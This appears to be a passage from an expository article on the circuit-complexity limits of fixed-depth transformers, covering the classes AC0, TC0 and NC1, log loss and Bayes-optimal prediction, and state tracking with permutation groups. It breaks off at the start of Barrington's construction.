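# Circuit-complexity limits of fixed-depth transformers and state-space models, and the predictors they converge to

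## Circuits, next-token prediction and log loss

Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, measures how hard a problem is by how many gates a logic circuit needs to solve it and how many gates a signal must pass through in a row. Researchers now also apply it to neural networks, especially the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that circuit complexity suits transformers because they have a fixed number of layers and each layer processes all positions at once. A transformer therefore resembles a shallow circuit with many wires more than a program that steps through a text symbol by symbol.

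A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far, and training moves those probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. The theory of prediction deals with how good these probabilities can get, which may be limited by what circuit theory shows the network can compute.

### Circuits and the classes they define

A Boolean circuit computes one output bit from n input bits. It consists of gates, each of which applies AND, OR or NOT to the bits on its incoming wires, and the wires never form a loop. A circuit's size is its number of gates, its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, and its fan-in is the largest number of inputs to any one gate. For example, Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, use a circuit that tests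 whether a string of five bits contains two adjacent ones. Four AND gates, one for each neighbouring pair, feed a single OR gate, so the circuit has size 5 and depth 2.

Depth corresponds to time on a parallel machine. Suppose every gate takes one clock tick and the machine has as many processors as it can use. The four AND gates run in the first tick, and the OR gate, which needs their outputs, runs in the second. A circuit of depth d therefore takes d ticks whatever its size, and its size measures the total work.

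A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, but the question about adjacent ones applies to strings of any length. Complexity theorists therefore study a circuit family, which has one circuit C_n for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. For adjacent ones, the family needs n gates and depth 2 at every length. The circuits for different lengths can be unrelated, and Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* that such a family can solve even some undecidable problems, since each circuit can have the right answer for its length built in. A uniformity condition rules this out by requiring that a single algorithm can describe C_n, given n, using little time or memory.

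A complexity class is the set of problems that circuit families or ordinary computers can solve within stated limits. The three circuit classes below require polynomial size, meaning the number of gates stays below some fixed power of n.

- AC0: constant depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates, where AND and OR may take any number of inputs. The test for adjacent ones belongs here.
- TC0: the same as AC0, with majority gates added. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. By feeding it some constant bits one can turn it into a threshold gate, which outputs 1 when at least k of its inputs are 1, for any chosen k. Sorting, integer multiplication and integer division are all in TC0.
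- NC1: gates with at most two inputs, and depth that may grow in proportion to log n. With two inputs per gate, a circuit of depth d can depend on at most 2^d input bits, so logarithmic depth is the least that lets the output depend on the whole input.
- L: problems that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can solve with working memory of about log n bits. That is room for a fixed number of counters, or of pointers to positions in the input.
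- P: problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

For uniform families, these classes form a chain:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P

TC0 contains AC0 by definition. NC1 contains TC0 because a logarithmic-depth circuit of two-input gates can compute majority, and replacing each majority gate in a constant-depth circuit with such a circuit keeps the total depth logarithmic. L contains NC1 because a machine with logarithmic memory can evaluate an NC1 circuit by traversing it and storing only the current path. P contains L because a machine with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many distinct configurations, and if it ran for longer than that, it would repeat one and loop forever.

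Only the first of these four inclusions has been proved strict. Furst, Saxe and Sipser showed in the early 1980s that parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones) is outside AC0, though it is in TC0. Whether TC0 equals NC1 is open, and as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, nobody has even ruled out that TC0 equals P. Most complexity theorists expect the classes to differ. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and internal numbers of about log n bits can compute only functions in TC0, so a claim that it cannot solve some problem in NC1 is usually conditional on the unproved conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1.

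### Parity of eight bits

The string 10110110 has five ones, so its parity is odd. A reader going from left to right needs one bit of memory, which flips at each 1, and takes eight sequential steps. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses this parity counter as an elementary example of a finite-state machine.

A tree of XOR gates computes parity faster. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and it can be built from a few AND, OR and NOT gates. Four XOR gates combine the neighbouring pairs 10, 11, 01 and 10 into 1, 0, 1 and 1. Two more combine these into 1 and 0, and a last gate outputs 1, the correct answer. This tree has seven gates in three levels. For n bits, the tree has n − 1 gates and about log₂ n levels, which puts parity in NC1.

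Threshold gates do it in a number of levels that does not grow at all. The construction, which *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) sets out with its proof, counts the ones in a single step. Eight gates G₁ to G₈ all take the whole string, and G_k outputs 1 if the string has at least k ones. For 10110110 the gates G₁ to G₅ output 1 and the other three output 0. The final gate forms the alternating sum

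G₁ − G₂ + G₃ − G₄ + G₅ − G₆ + G₇ − G₈ = 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 1

and outputs 1 if the sum is at least 1. With four ones the terms would cancel to 0, and in general the sum is 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. The minus signs are a convenience: if NOT gates flip G₂, G₄, G₆ and G₈, the final gate can be a plain majority gate over eight bits, at the price of one more level.

Without threshold gates, a constant-depth circuit needs very many gates to compute parity. The simplest depth-2 circuit has one AND gate for each string of odd parity, with an OR gate on top. Each AND gate has to take all n bits, because a gate that left one out would also accept a string of even parity. So each of the 2^(n−1) odd strings needs its own AND gate.

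| Circuit for parity | Gates, 8 bits | Levels, 8 bits | Gates, 1,024 bits | Levels, 1,024 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of XOR gates | 7 | 3 | 1,023 | 10 |
| Threshold gates, alternating sum | 9 | 2 | 1,025 | 2 |
| OR of AND gates (NOT gates on the inputs left out) | 129 | 2 | 2^1023 + 1 | 2 |

All three circuits are small at eight bits. The classes describe how circuit size and depth grow with input length, so they don't limit what a network can do at one fixed length if it is large enough to store the answers.

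Adding levels of AND and OR gates helps, but Johan Håstad proved that a circuit of any fixed depth d made of AND, OR and NOT gates still needs exponentially many gates to compute the parity of n bits. *Separating Circuits* (2021) gives a version of the argument, which sets most of the input bits to 0 or 1 at random and leaves a few free. With high probability, the two layers of gates nearest the inputs then become so simple that their order can be swapped, turning an AND of ORs into an OR of ANDs or the reverse. The swapped layer merges with the layer of the same kind above it, and the circuit loses a level. Repeating this leaves a circuit of depth 2 whose lower gates take only a few bits each. But parity with some bits fixed is still parity (or its opposite) on the free bits, and at depth 2 that requires lower gates that take every free bit. This contradiction rules out any circuit with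 fewer than 2^(n^(1/(d−1))/10) gates, which is 2^100 for a million bits at depth 3.

### Prediction and log loss

A sequence model takes a context, the tokens so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token in a string gives its probability for the whole string. A yes-or-no problem such as parity becomes next-token prediction when the next token is the answer, so the model has to put its probability on the right symbol.

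The usual training objective is the log loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the token which came next. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. Write P for the true distribution of the next token in some context and Q for the model's distribution. The expected log loss then splits in two:

−Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x) + Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

The first term on the right is the entropy H(P), the uncertainty in the source. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), the extra expected loss from using Q when P is correct. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. Only the divergence depends on the model, so the same parameters minimise both the loss and the divergence, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states formally.

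Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.8, and a model predicts heads with probability 0.9. The model's log loss is −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits on heads and −log₂ 0.1 = 3.322 bits on tails, for an average of 0.8 × 0.152 + 0.2 × 3.322 = 0.786 bits. The coin's entropy is 0.722 bits, so the model's overconfidence adds 0.064 bits to its average loss.

| Model's probability of heads | Log loss (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
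|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| 0.6 | 0.854 | 0.722 | 0.132 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.786 | 0.722 | 0.064 |

The Bayes-optimal predictor gives the true probabilities conditional on each context, so the divergence is zero everywhere. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained small transformers on sequences of flips from a coin whose bias was either 0.2 or 0.8, chosen with equal probability for each sequence. Before the first flip, the optimal prediction for heads is 0.5, although neither coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. The optimal prediction is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 after one head and about 0.76 after two. Someone who knew the bias would do better, but no predictor based only on the flips can have a lower expected loss. The optimal prediction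 for this source requires only a count of heads and tails.

Over 256 predictions, a two-layer transformer trained on the two possible biases had a total log loss 2.293 bits lower than one trained on biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, very close to the 2.290-bit difference between the corresponding Bayesian predictors. In a harder source, two independent random chains were hidden behind sixteen scrambled labels. After 1,024 tokens, the two-layer models' loss on this source was still 0.143 and 0.134 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the source's parameters, compared with 0.038 for the Bayesian predictor and 0.040 for eight-layer models. The eight-layer models also had more training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of depth from that of data. It does show that the gap to the optimum shrank with more resources, at least for sources of this kind.

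Some gaps in log loss do not shrink with more training. Consider a source that emits eight fair coin flips as bits, then their parity as a ninth bit. No predictor can average less than one bit of loss on each of the first eight. The Bayes-optimal predictor has zero loss on the ninth, but a predictor that sees only the last seven bits can do no better than assign probability 0.5 and lose a full bit, because the bit outside its window is a fair coin flip. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) gives the general form, in which the best predictor with a window of l tokens has its own minimum loss, and its divergence from the source is that minimum minus the source's entropy.

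The window limits the information available to a network. A network with access to every bit may still lack the depth to combine them, and it can then also fall short of the Bayes-optimal loss, by an amount that depends on how often it errs. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) separates this kind of shortfall from imperfect training by splitting a trained model's divergence into an optimisation error and the smallest divergence that any model of its class can reach. For a class with stated limits on size and depth, the loss at that smallest divergence is the class's bounded optimum.

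As a network of a given design gets more parameters and training data, its loss can fall towards a limit. Is the predictor at that limit Bayes-optimal, or a different one that the design determines?

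## Why a fixed-depth transformer stays inside TC0

Transformers with a fixed number of layers and numbers of about log n bits can compute only functions in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved this in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, in the form that later work builds on. Their proof replaces each operation in a layer with a circuit and adds up the depths.

### What a layer computes

A transformer first turns each of its n input tokens into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its position. Each layer then replaces these vectors, h₁ to hₙ, with n new ones in two stages.

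The first stage is attention. For each position i, the network computes a score s(hᵢ, hⱼ) for every position j, divides the scores by their sum Zᵢ, and uses the results as weights in an average of the vectors:

aᵢ = Σⱼ (s(hᵢ, hⱼ) / Zᵢ) · hⱼ, where Zᵢ = Σⱼ s(hᵢ, hⱼ)

In a standard transformer, learned matrices turn hᵢ into a query vector and hⱼ into a key vector. The score is computed by dividing their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) by a constant and taking the exponential. The exponential and this normalisation together are called softmax. A layer computes several such averages in parallel, called heads. Language models restrict the sums to j ≤ i so that later tokens cannot affect earlier predictions, which only removes some wires from the circuit.

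The second stage applies the same feedforward network at every position. At position i, the network computes the new vector from the head outputs and the old vector. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next-token probabilities.

Log precision here means that each vector, and each intermediate result, has at most c log₂ n bits for some constant c. A vector can therefore store its own position in the text or pointers to a few other positions, but not a copy of the whole input. Merrill and Sabharwal argue that this resembles practice, since 16 or 32 bits per number is small compared with GPT-3's input limit of 2,048 tokens.

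### One layer as a circuit

A function of c log₂ n bits has only 2^(c log₂ n) = n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can store the whole function as a table. Each possible input gets one AND gate that detects it, and each output bit is an OR of the AND gates for the inputs where that bit is 1. With NOT gates at the bottom, the depth is 3. For m output bits, the circuit has at most n^c + c log₂ n + m gates. The depth-2 circuit for parity had the same design, but its table had to cover the entire input. At 1,024 tokens, a table for a function of two 10-bit numbers has about a million entries, a number that grows as n².

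Most of a transformer layer consists of functions small enough for such tables. The simulation goes as follows.

1. Embedding. The starting vector hᵢ depends on one token and one position, which together take about log n bits. A table of depth 3 produces it.
2. Scores. The score s(hᵢ, hⱼ) is a function of 2c log₂ n bits. A single table of depth 3 covers the matrix products, the dot product and the exponential together. The circuit has n² copies of this table, one for each pair of positions, which all work at the same time.
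3. Normaliser. Zᵢ is a sum of n scores. No polynomial-size table can do this, because the n scores together have far more than log n bits. The circuit uses threshold gates instead, with some constant depth D.
4. Division and weighting. One score, Zᵢ and hⱼ together have 3c log₂ n bits, so a table of depth 3 can divide the score by Zᵢ and multiply the result by hⱼ.
5. Weighted sum. Adding the n weighted vectors again takes threshold gates and depth D.
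6. Feedforward network. With k heads, its inputs have (k + 1)c log₂ n bits, and one more table of depth 3 computes the new vector.

Steps 2 to 6 contribute 9 + 2D levels for each layer, and the embedding adds 3. A transformer with d layers therefore has a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2D)d

Neither d nor D depends on n, so a 12-layer network gives a circuit of depth 111 + 24D whether the input has a hundred tokens or a million. The circuit gets larger as the input grows, but its size stays below a power of n whose exponent depends on the precision and the number of heads.

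The argument covers any score function and any function applied position by position, as long as their inputs and outputs have O(log n) bits, and it does not depend on the formula for softmax. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, fit into the table in step 6. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer faces a similar limit, and they call this the parallelism tradeoff.

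Merrill and Sabharwal prove the result for yes-or-no problems but note that it extends to choosing among many classes, such as the possible next tokens. A TC0 circuit can therefore compute the probability the network assigns to each next token, to the precision the network uses. The bound applies to one pass through the network. The argument no longer applies if the model writes out intermediate steps and takes them as further input (chain of thought), or if the number of layers grows with n.

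### Adding n numbers in constant depth

AC0 circuits, which use only AND, OR and NOT gates, cannot do the additions in steps 3 and 5. If every score is equal and each vector holds one input bit, the sum is the number of ones in the input. The last binary digit of that sum is the parity of the input, which no AC0 circuit can compute.

A constant-depth circuit with threshold gates can add n whole numbers. It splits the binary digits of every number into blocks of log₂ n digits. Within one block, each number contributes less than n, so the block's total is below n² and fits in the width of two blocks. For each t up to n², one threshold gate tests whether the total is at least t, with a digit worth 2^k feeding the gate through 2^k wires to give it its full value. The pattern of gate outputs identifies the total, and a table converts it to binary. The totals of the even-numbered blocks do not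 overlap, nor do those of the odd-numbered blocks, so the circuit can join each set into one long number. AND, OR and NOT gates can then add the two long numbers in constant depth.

For example, with n = 4, the numbers 13, 7, 10 and 6 are 1101, 0111, 1010 and 0110 in binary. Each number splits into two blocks of two digits. The lower blocks are 1, 3, 2 and 2, which add up to 8, and the upper blocks are 3, 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 7. The upper total is multiplied by 4, so the sum is 8 + 4 × 7 = 36.

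Networks usually work with floating-point numbers, which have the form m · 2^e. Under log precision, the exponent e can take only polynomially many values, so shifting m by e places gives a whole number with polynomially many digits. The circuit of Merrill and Sabharwal converts each floating-point number in this way, adds the whole numbers exactly, and rounds only the total, keeping its leading digits.

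### Which circuits an algorithm can generate

So far the argument shows only that a suitable circuit exists for each input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal's main theorem adds that a Turing machine with logarithmic memory can write down the circuit, given n. The machine needs counters for the layer, the position and the table entry. It also has to compute the table entries, so the theorem assumes that every function inside the network can be computed in O(log n) memory. Without that assumption the circuits still exist, but one of the tables could contain the answers to an undecidable problem.

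Merrill and Sabharwal then tightened the result in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) by showing that a machine can answer a question about any single gate or wire in time proportional to log n, which is a stricter condition than logarithmic memory. The TC0 circuit families that meet this condition solve exactly the problems definable in first-order logic with an extra quantifier meaning "for more than half of the positions".

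### Attention that picks single positions

The first circuit bounds for transformers concerned hard attention, a simpler kind in which a head copies the vector with the highest score instead of averaging. Hahn studied it in 2020, and Hao, Angluin and Frank in 2022. As Merrill and Sabharwal recount, transformers with hard attention solve only problems in non-uniform AC0, which does not contain majority.

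A layer that attends only to the highest-scoring position needs no threshold gates to simulate, because no step adds n numbers. A lookup table compares two scores, and an AND gate over all rivals then tests whether position j has the highest score, with ties going to the leftmost position. Each output bit is an OR over all j of "position j has the highest score, and its vector has a 1 in that bit".

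Hard attention can be used to compute majority if tied positions share the attention equally. When all scores are equal, a head outputs the average of the input, which is 5/8 for the string 10110110, and the feedforward network can compare this average with 1/2. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith placed transformers with this average-hard attention in non-uniform TC0. According to the survey by Strobl and colleagues, Lena Strobl strengthened the bound in 2023 to TC0 circuits that a logarithmic-memory machine can generate. Hard attention mostly serves as a simplified model for proofs, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that only softmax is in wide use.

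### Constant precision and the order of rounding

Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, whatever the length of the input, so the functions a network can compute depend on when it rounds.

*Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) studies encoders, which are transformers where each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Its model computes each average over positions exactly, then rounds it to a fixed number of bits. The position vectors repeat with a fixed period, as sine and cosine waves of rational frequency do.

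Every intermediate value then comes from a finite set, so a formula can describe each operation at a single position by listing all cases. Only the averages require counting. The resulting logic, FOC[+;MOD], can count the positions that have some property, and it can add and compare the counts. For example, it can define the strings with as many zeros as ones by stating that, for some number x, exactly x positions hold 0 and exactly x positions hold 1. The only facts it can state about a single position are the symbol there and the remainder when the position number is divided by some fixed m. It cannot state that one position comes before another.

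The logic FOC[+;MOD] defines strictly fewer languages than uniform TC0. For example, it cannot define the language of strings 0ⁿ1ⁿ (n zeros followed by n ones), which TC0 circuits recognise easily. Suppose a formula uses only remainders modulo 4. Swapping the symbols at positions 1 and 5 of 00001111 gives 10000111. These positions have the same remainder, so the formula cannot distinguish the two strings, although only the first has the right form. For other moduli, the same argument works with their product in place of 4. Since FOC[+;MOD] can define every language that a fixed-precision transformer encoder recognises, these encoders cannot recognise all of TC0. A transformer with unlimited precision can recognise every language that FOC[+;MOD] defines.

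Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, consider a model closer to hardware, which rounds after every addition. The result can then depend heavily on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, adding 0.4 to 10 a hundred times gives exactly 50, but if each result is rounded to two significant decimal digits, 10.4 becomes 10 every time and the total stays at 10. If the 10 is added last instead, the running total climbs to 10 and stays there until the final addition brings it to 20.

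Li and colleagues prove that a constant-precision transformer that rounds in this way computes only functions in AC0, even if its vectors have polynomially many entries. A running total with a fixed number of bits has finitely many possible values, so a finite-state machine can compute the sum by reading one number at a time. Rounded addition preserves order, so if x ≥ x′, then x + y is still at least x′ + y after rounding. If adding a block of numbers raises the total from x to a higher value, adding the same block again therefore cannot lower it, and the total never returns to x. The same holds in the other direction. Repeating a block thus cannot make the machine cycle between states, as a parity counter does. A classical theorem says that AC0 circuits can simulate every finite-state machine without such cycles.

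The two constant-precision bounds, AC0 and FOC[+;MOD], describe different models, and neither class contains the other. If a network computes the average of the input bits exactly and then truncates it to one binary digit, one can tell from that digit whether at least half the bits are ones, which no AC0 circuit can determine. The language 0ⁿ1ⁿ is in AC0 but cannot be defined in FOC[+;MOD]. It is in AC0 because it contains only one string of each even length, which a single AND gate can test for.

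At logarithmic precision, the number of possible totals grows with n, so Li and colleagues need another proof. They show that the network stays inside TC0 if it uses fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits before and after the point. Adding two fixed-point numbers is exact unless the total exceeds the largest value the format can hold, so the order of addition matters only in that case. Li and colleagues leave the question open for floating-point numbers with log n bits of precision and rounding after every addition, even if the exponent has only a constant number of bits.

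### More than log n bits

Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, finds that in most cases higher precision cannot take a transformer out of TC0. DLOGTIME-uniform is the standard name for the log-time condition on circuits described above.

Chiang's proof for average-hard attention needs no rounding. If the weights are fractions, every value in the network is a fraction too, and the circuit can store its numerator and denominator as whole numbers. Adding n fractions over a common denominator can give a fraction up to about n times as long. After L layers, the values have at most about p · n^L bits, where p is the number of bits in a position vector. For a fixed L this is polynomial, and TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers of polynomial length. The proof leaves out layer normalisation, whose square roots would not give fractions.

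The second result covers softmax with floating-point numbers of polynomially many bits. An exponent with that many bits can be exponentially large, so converting the number to an integer, as Merrill and Sabharwal do, would take exponentially many digits. Chiang instead groups the n numbers so that those with similar exponents are together. The exponents within a group are close enough to add the numbers exactly, and the gaps between groups are so wide that the group total largest in magnitude determines the rounded sum. The exception is when that total lies exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and then only the sign of the next group's total matters. A lookup table for the exponential function would be too large at this precision, so the circuit computes the function from the first terms of its Taylor series (an infinite sum of powers), using about one term per bit of accuracy.

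Chiang proves that, for any chosen k, a TC0 circuit can approximate the output of any standard softmax transformer computing with exact real numbers to within 2^(−n^k). The values inside the network stay below a bound that does not depend on n, and each operation magnifies earlier errors by at most a factor proportional to n, so a fixed number of operations magnifies them only polynomially. The theorem assumes that layer normalisation includes the usual small constant under the square root, which keeps the divisor away from zero. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that the way layer normalisation is modelled can drastically change a transformer's power.

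An exact softmax transformer is therefore confined to TC0 if it accepts or rejects with a margin of at least 2^(−n^k) for some k, where n is the input length and the margin is the output's distance from zero. Chiang says the precision in these theorems goes far beyond anything practical.

Chiang's results do not answer the question that Li and colleagues left open, because his floating-point theorem assumes that the network adds the n numbers exactly and then rounds. The margin theorem avoids rounding by bounding only the final error. It therefore covers a floating-point network that gives the same answers as an exact network with a sufficient margin, but not one that uses rounding to compute something no exact network computes.

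### What it takes to reach all of TC0

The results so far are upper limits, and they leave open whether transformers can do everything that TC0 circuits can. Merrill and Sabharwal partly answer this by constructing a transformer that takes a description of a threshold circuit and the circuit's input, and computes the output. It uses two layers for each level of the circuit. In the first, the token for each wire copies the value of the gate that the wire comes from. In the second, attention averages the values of each gate's incoming wires, and the feedforward network computes the gate's output by comparing this average with the gate's threshold. For example, if 3 of 5 wires carry a 1, the network compares 3/5 with the threshold. A circuit of depth d therefore takes 2d layers.

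This construction requires the input to include a description of the circuit. Without that description, the number of tokens limits the amount of computation. Each head computes about n² scores in each layer, and the circuit that simulates a given transformer has at most about n^k gates for one fixed k, but TC0 allows circuits of any polynomial size, including n^(k+1).

A counting argument shows that the shortfall is real when the network may have unrelated weights for each input length. Suppose each vector has about log₂ n entries of log₂ n bits. The n position vectors then make up most of the network's description and take about n(log₂ n)² bits, or 102,400 bits at n = 1,024. There are therefore about 2^102,400 different networks at this length, up to a constant factor in the exponent. But there are 2^(n²) different yes-or-no functions of the first 2 log₂ n input bits alone, or 2^1,048,576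 at this length, and a lookup table with about n² gates can compute any one of them. For long enough inputs, such transformers can compute almost none of these functions, although the lookup tables put them all in AC0.

Li and colleagues prove that transformers with vectors of logarithmic length are strictly weaker than those with vectors of polynomial length at the same precision. With polynomial length and logarithmic precision, transformers compute exactly the functions in non-uniform TC0.

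The counting argument does not carry over to uniform families, where one algorithm must produce the network for every input length. Nobody has proved that allowing larger polynomial sizes adds power to uniform TC0 circuits. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that ordinary uniform transformers with about log n bits per vector cannot compute some functions in TC0, unless larger polynomial sizes add no power.

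### Blank tokens as workspace

Another way to give a transformer more room to compute is to append blank tokens to the input. If n tokens come with n² blanks, the network has about n² positions and computes about n⁴ scores per head in each layer, without adding weights or layers. The blanks carry no information, but their vectors can store intermediate results.

In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade prove that constant-depth transformers with vectors of logarithmic length and polynomially many blanks compute exactly AC0 at constant precision and exactly TC0 at logarithmic precision. Each blank stands for one gate or wire of the circuit, and its position vector records what it connects to. Two layers then carry out one level of the circuit, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, but the input does not have to describe the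 circuit. London and Kanade also trained two-layer transformers on parity, which the networks learned with blanks but appeared unable to learn without them.

In these proofs, the network may change with the input length. Svete and colleagues report that Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that networks with the same weights at every length, given average-hard attention, log precision and polynomially many blanks, compute exactly FO-uniform TC0. This class contains the problems solved by TC0 circuits whose wiring can be described in first-order logic.

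Svete and colleagues then examine which design choices matter once a transformer has blanks. Their theorem covers families of fixed-depth transformers that use fixed-point arithmetic and polynomially many blanks. A logarithmic-memory machine must be able to generate each transformer from n and compute its position vectors and softmax temperature, which controls how sharply attention concentrates on the highest scores. The main condition is on volume, the number of entries in a vector times the number of bits per entry. Volume must grow at least as fast as log n, since otherwise the vectors cannot distinguish n positions, and the number of entries may grow at most polynomially.

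Under these conditions, what the transformers can compute depends only on their precision. If each number has a constant number of bits, they compute exactly L-uniform AC0, where "L-uniform" means that a logarithmic-memory machine can generate the circuits. If the number of bits grows as log n, they compute exactly L-uniform TC0, and using more bits, up to any polynomial in n, does not enlarge this class. These results hold for both softmax and average-hard attention, and for vectors of any permitted length. To meet the volume condition, the vectors need at least about log n entries at constant precision, but a constant number is enough at log precision.

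Precision can thus make up for short vectors, but adding entries cannot make up for low precision, because a threshold gate needs a count that grows with the input, and a fixed number of bits cannot hold one. Svete and colleagues show that a constant number of entries is enough. In their construction, a token that must fetch the value at position t carries the two entries √(1/t) and √(1 − 1/t). These form a unit vector, whose dot product with another such vector is largest when the two are equal, so the score is highest at position t. For large t, it exceeds the next highest score by roughly 1/(8t³). Numbers with log n bits can represent this difference, and a low enough temperature then puts nearly all the attention on position t.

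In the table, "within" means an upper bound, and "exactly" means matching upper and lower bounds. All rows assume a fixed number of layers and a single pass through the network.

| Assumptions | Class | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention to one position | Within non-uniform AC0 | Hahn; Hao, Angluin and Frank, as Merrill and Sabharwal recount |
| Average-hard attention, log precision | Within L-uniform TC0 | Strobl, as Strobl and colleagues recount |
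| Any attention function, log precision, sums rounded once | Within L-uniform TC0, later log-time-uniform TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal; *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* |
| Constant precision, periodic position vectors, averages rounded once | Within FOC[+;MOD], strictly inside uniform TC0 | Chiang and colleagues |
| Constant precision, rounding after every addition | Within AC0 | Li and colleagues |
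| Log-precision fixed-point numbers, rounding after every addition | Within TC0 | Li and colleagues |
| Log-precision floating-point numbers, rounding after every addition | Left open | Li and colleagues |
| Average-hard attention, exact fractions, no layer normalisation | Within log-time-uniform TC0 | Chiang |
| Softmax with polynomially many bits and sums rounded once, or exact softmax with a margin of at least 2^(−n^k) | Within log-time-uniform TC0 | Chiang |
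| Log precision, vectors of polynomial length, separate weights for each n | Exactly non-uniform TC0 | Li and colleagues |
| Polynomially many blanks, average-hard attention, log precision, one set of weights | Exactly FO-uniform TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal in 2025, as Svete and colleagues report |
| Polynomially many blanks, volume at least log n, constant precision, L-uniform family | Exactly L-uniform AC0 | Svete and colleagues |
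| Polynomially many blanks, volume at least log n, log or higher precision, L-uniform family | Exactly L-uniform TC0 | Svete and colleagues |

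## State tracking and the permutations of five objects

If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve some problems in NC1. In the standard examples, a text describes a sequence of changes to a small world, and the task is to work out the world's final state. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, call this state tracking. Depending on how the changes combine, some kinds of state tracking need only constant depth however long the sequence is, and others probably need more. Among shuffles, the harder kind first appears with five objects.

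### Word problems

A light switch is the simplest case of state tracking. Each update either flips the switch or leaves it alone, so the switch ends in a different state only if the number of flips is odd. Tracking it is therefore the parity problem. If 1 stands for a flip and 0 for no change, updates combine by addition modulo 2. The sequence 0011 sums to 0, so the switch ends as it began.

Any world with finitely many states works in a similar way. An update is a function from old states to new states, and two updates in a row give another such function. The functions that arise this way form a finite monoid, which is a finite set with an associative multiplication, meaning that (ab)c = a(bc), and an element that changes nothing. The word problem for a monoid is to compute the product of any given sequence of its elements. The product and the starting state determine the final state.

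A group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. Flipping the switch is its own inverse, and so is swapping two cups. An instruction such as "set x to 3" has no inverse, because it erases the old value.

A dial with 60 positions gives a larger group, Z60. Each update turns the dial by some number of positions. Updates combine by addition modulo 60, so their order does not matter and the group is commutative.

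Order matters for shuffles. Suppose three cups stand in a row, with a ball under the first. Swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2, and then those in positions 2 and 3, moves the ball to position 3. The same swaps in the opposite order move it to position 2.

The permutations of five objects form the group S5, which has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 elements. The half that an even number of swaps can produce form the group A5. The permutation (1 2 3 4 5) moves the object in position 1 to position 2, the one in position 2 to position 3, and so on, and moves the object in position 5 to position 1. Such a permutation is called a 5-cycle. The product ab here means applying a first, then b.

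Merrill and Petty's experiments, described later, also use the group A4 × Z5. Each of its elements pairs an even permutation of four objects with a number modulo 5, so the group has 12 × 5 = 60 elements. The order in which they are multiplied matters. Merrill and colleagues compare Z60, A4 × Z5 and A5 because all three have 60 elements, so the tasks differ only in the multiplication rule.

### What makes a group solvable

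The commutator of two elements a and b is the product aba⁻¹b⁻¹, which means doing a, doing b, undoing a, then undoing b. These steps always cancel in a commutative group, but in any other group some commutators have an effect.

The commutators in a group and all their products form a group called the commutator subgroup, which may be smaller than the original. We can then form the commutator subgroup of this subgroup, and so on. A group is solvable if only the element that changes nothing remains after some number of these steps.

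| Group | Example | Number of elements at the start and after each round | Solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z2 | Light switch | 2, 1 | Yes |
| Z60 | Dial with 60 positions | 60, 1 | Yes |
| A4 × Z5 | Even shuffles of four cups, with a five-position dial | 60, 4, 1 | Yes |
| S4 | All shuffles of four cups | 24, 12, 4, 1 | Yes |
| A5 | Even shuffles of five cups | 60, 60, 60, … | No |
| S5 | All shuffles of five cups | 120, 60, 60, … | No |

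In A4 × Z5, the first round of commutators eliminates the Z5 part and leaves four permutations from A4: the identity, which changes nothing, and the three that swap two pairs at once, (1 2)(3 4), (1 3)(2 4) and (1 4)(2 3). These four commute with each other, so the second round leaves only the identity.

With five objects, repeatedly taking commutators never reduces the group to the identity, because every 5-cycle is the commutator of two other 5-cycles and so remains after every round.

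### Four permutations that compute AND

David Barrington discovered that this property lets shuffles of five objects carry out logical operations. The proof in Barrington (1986), in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, starts from two 5-cycles:

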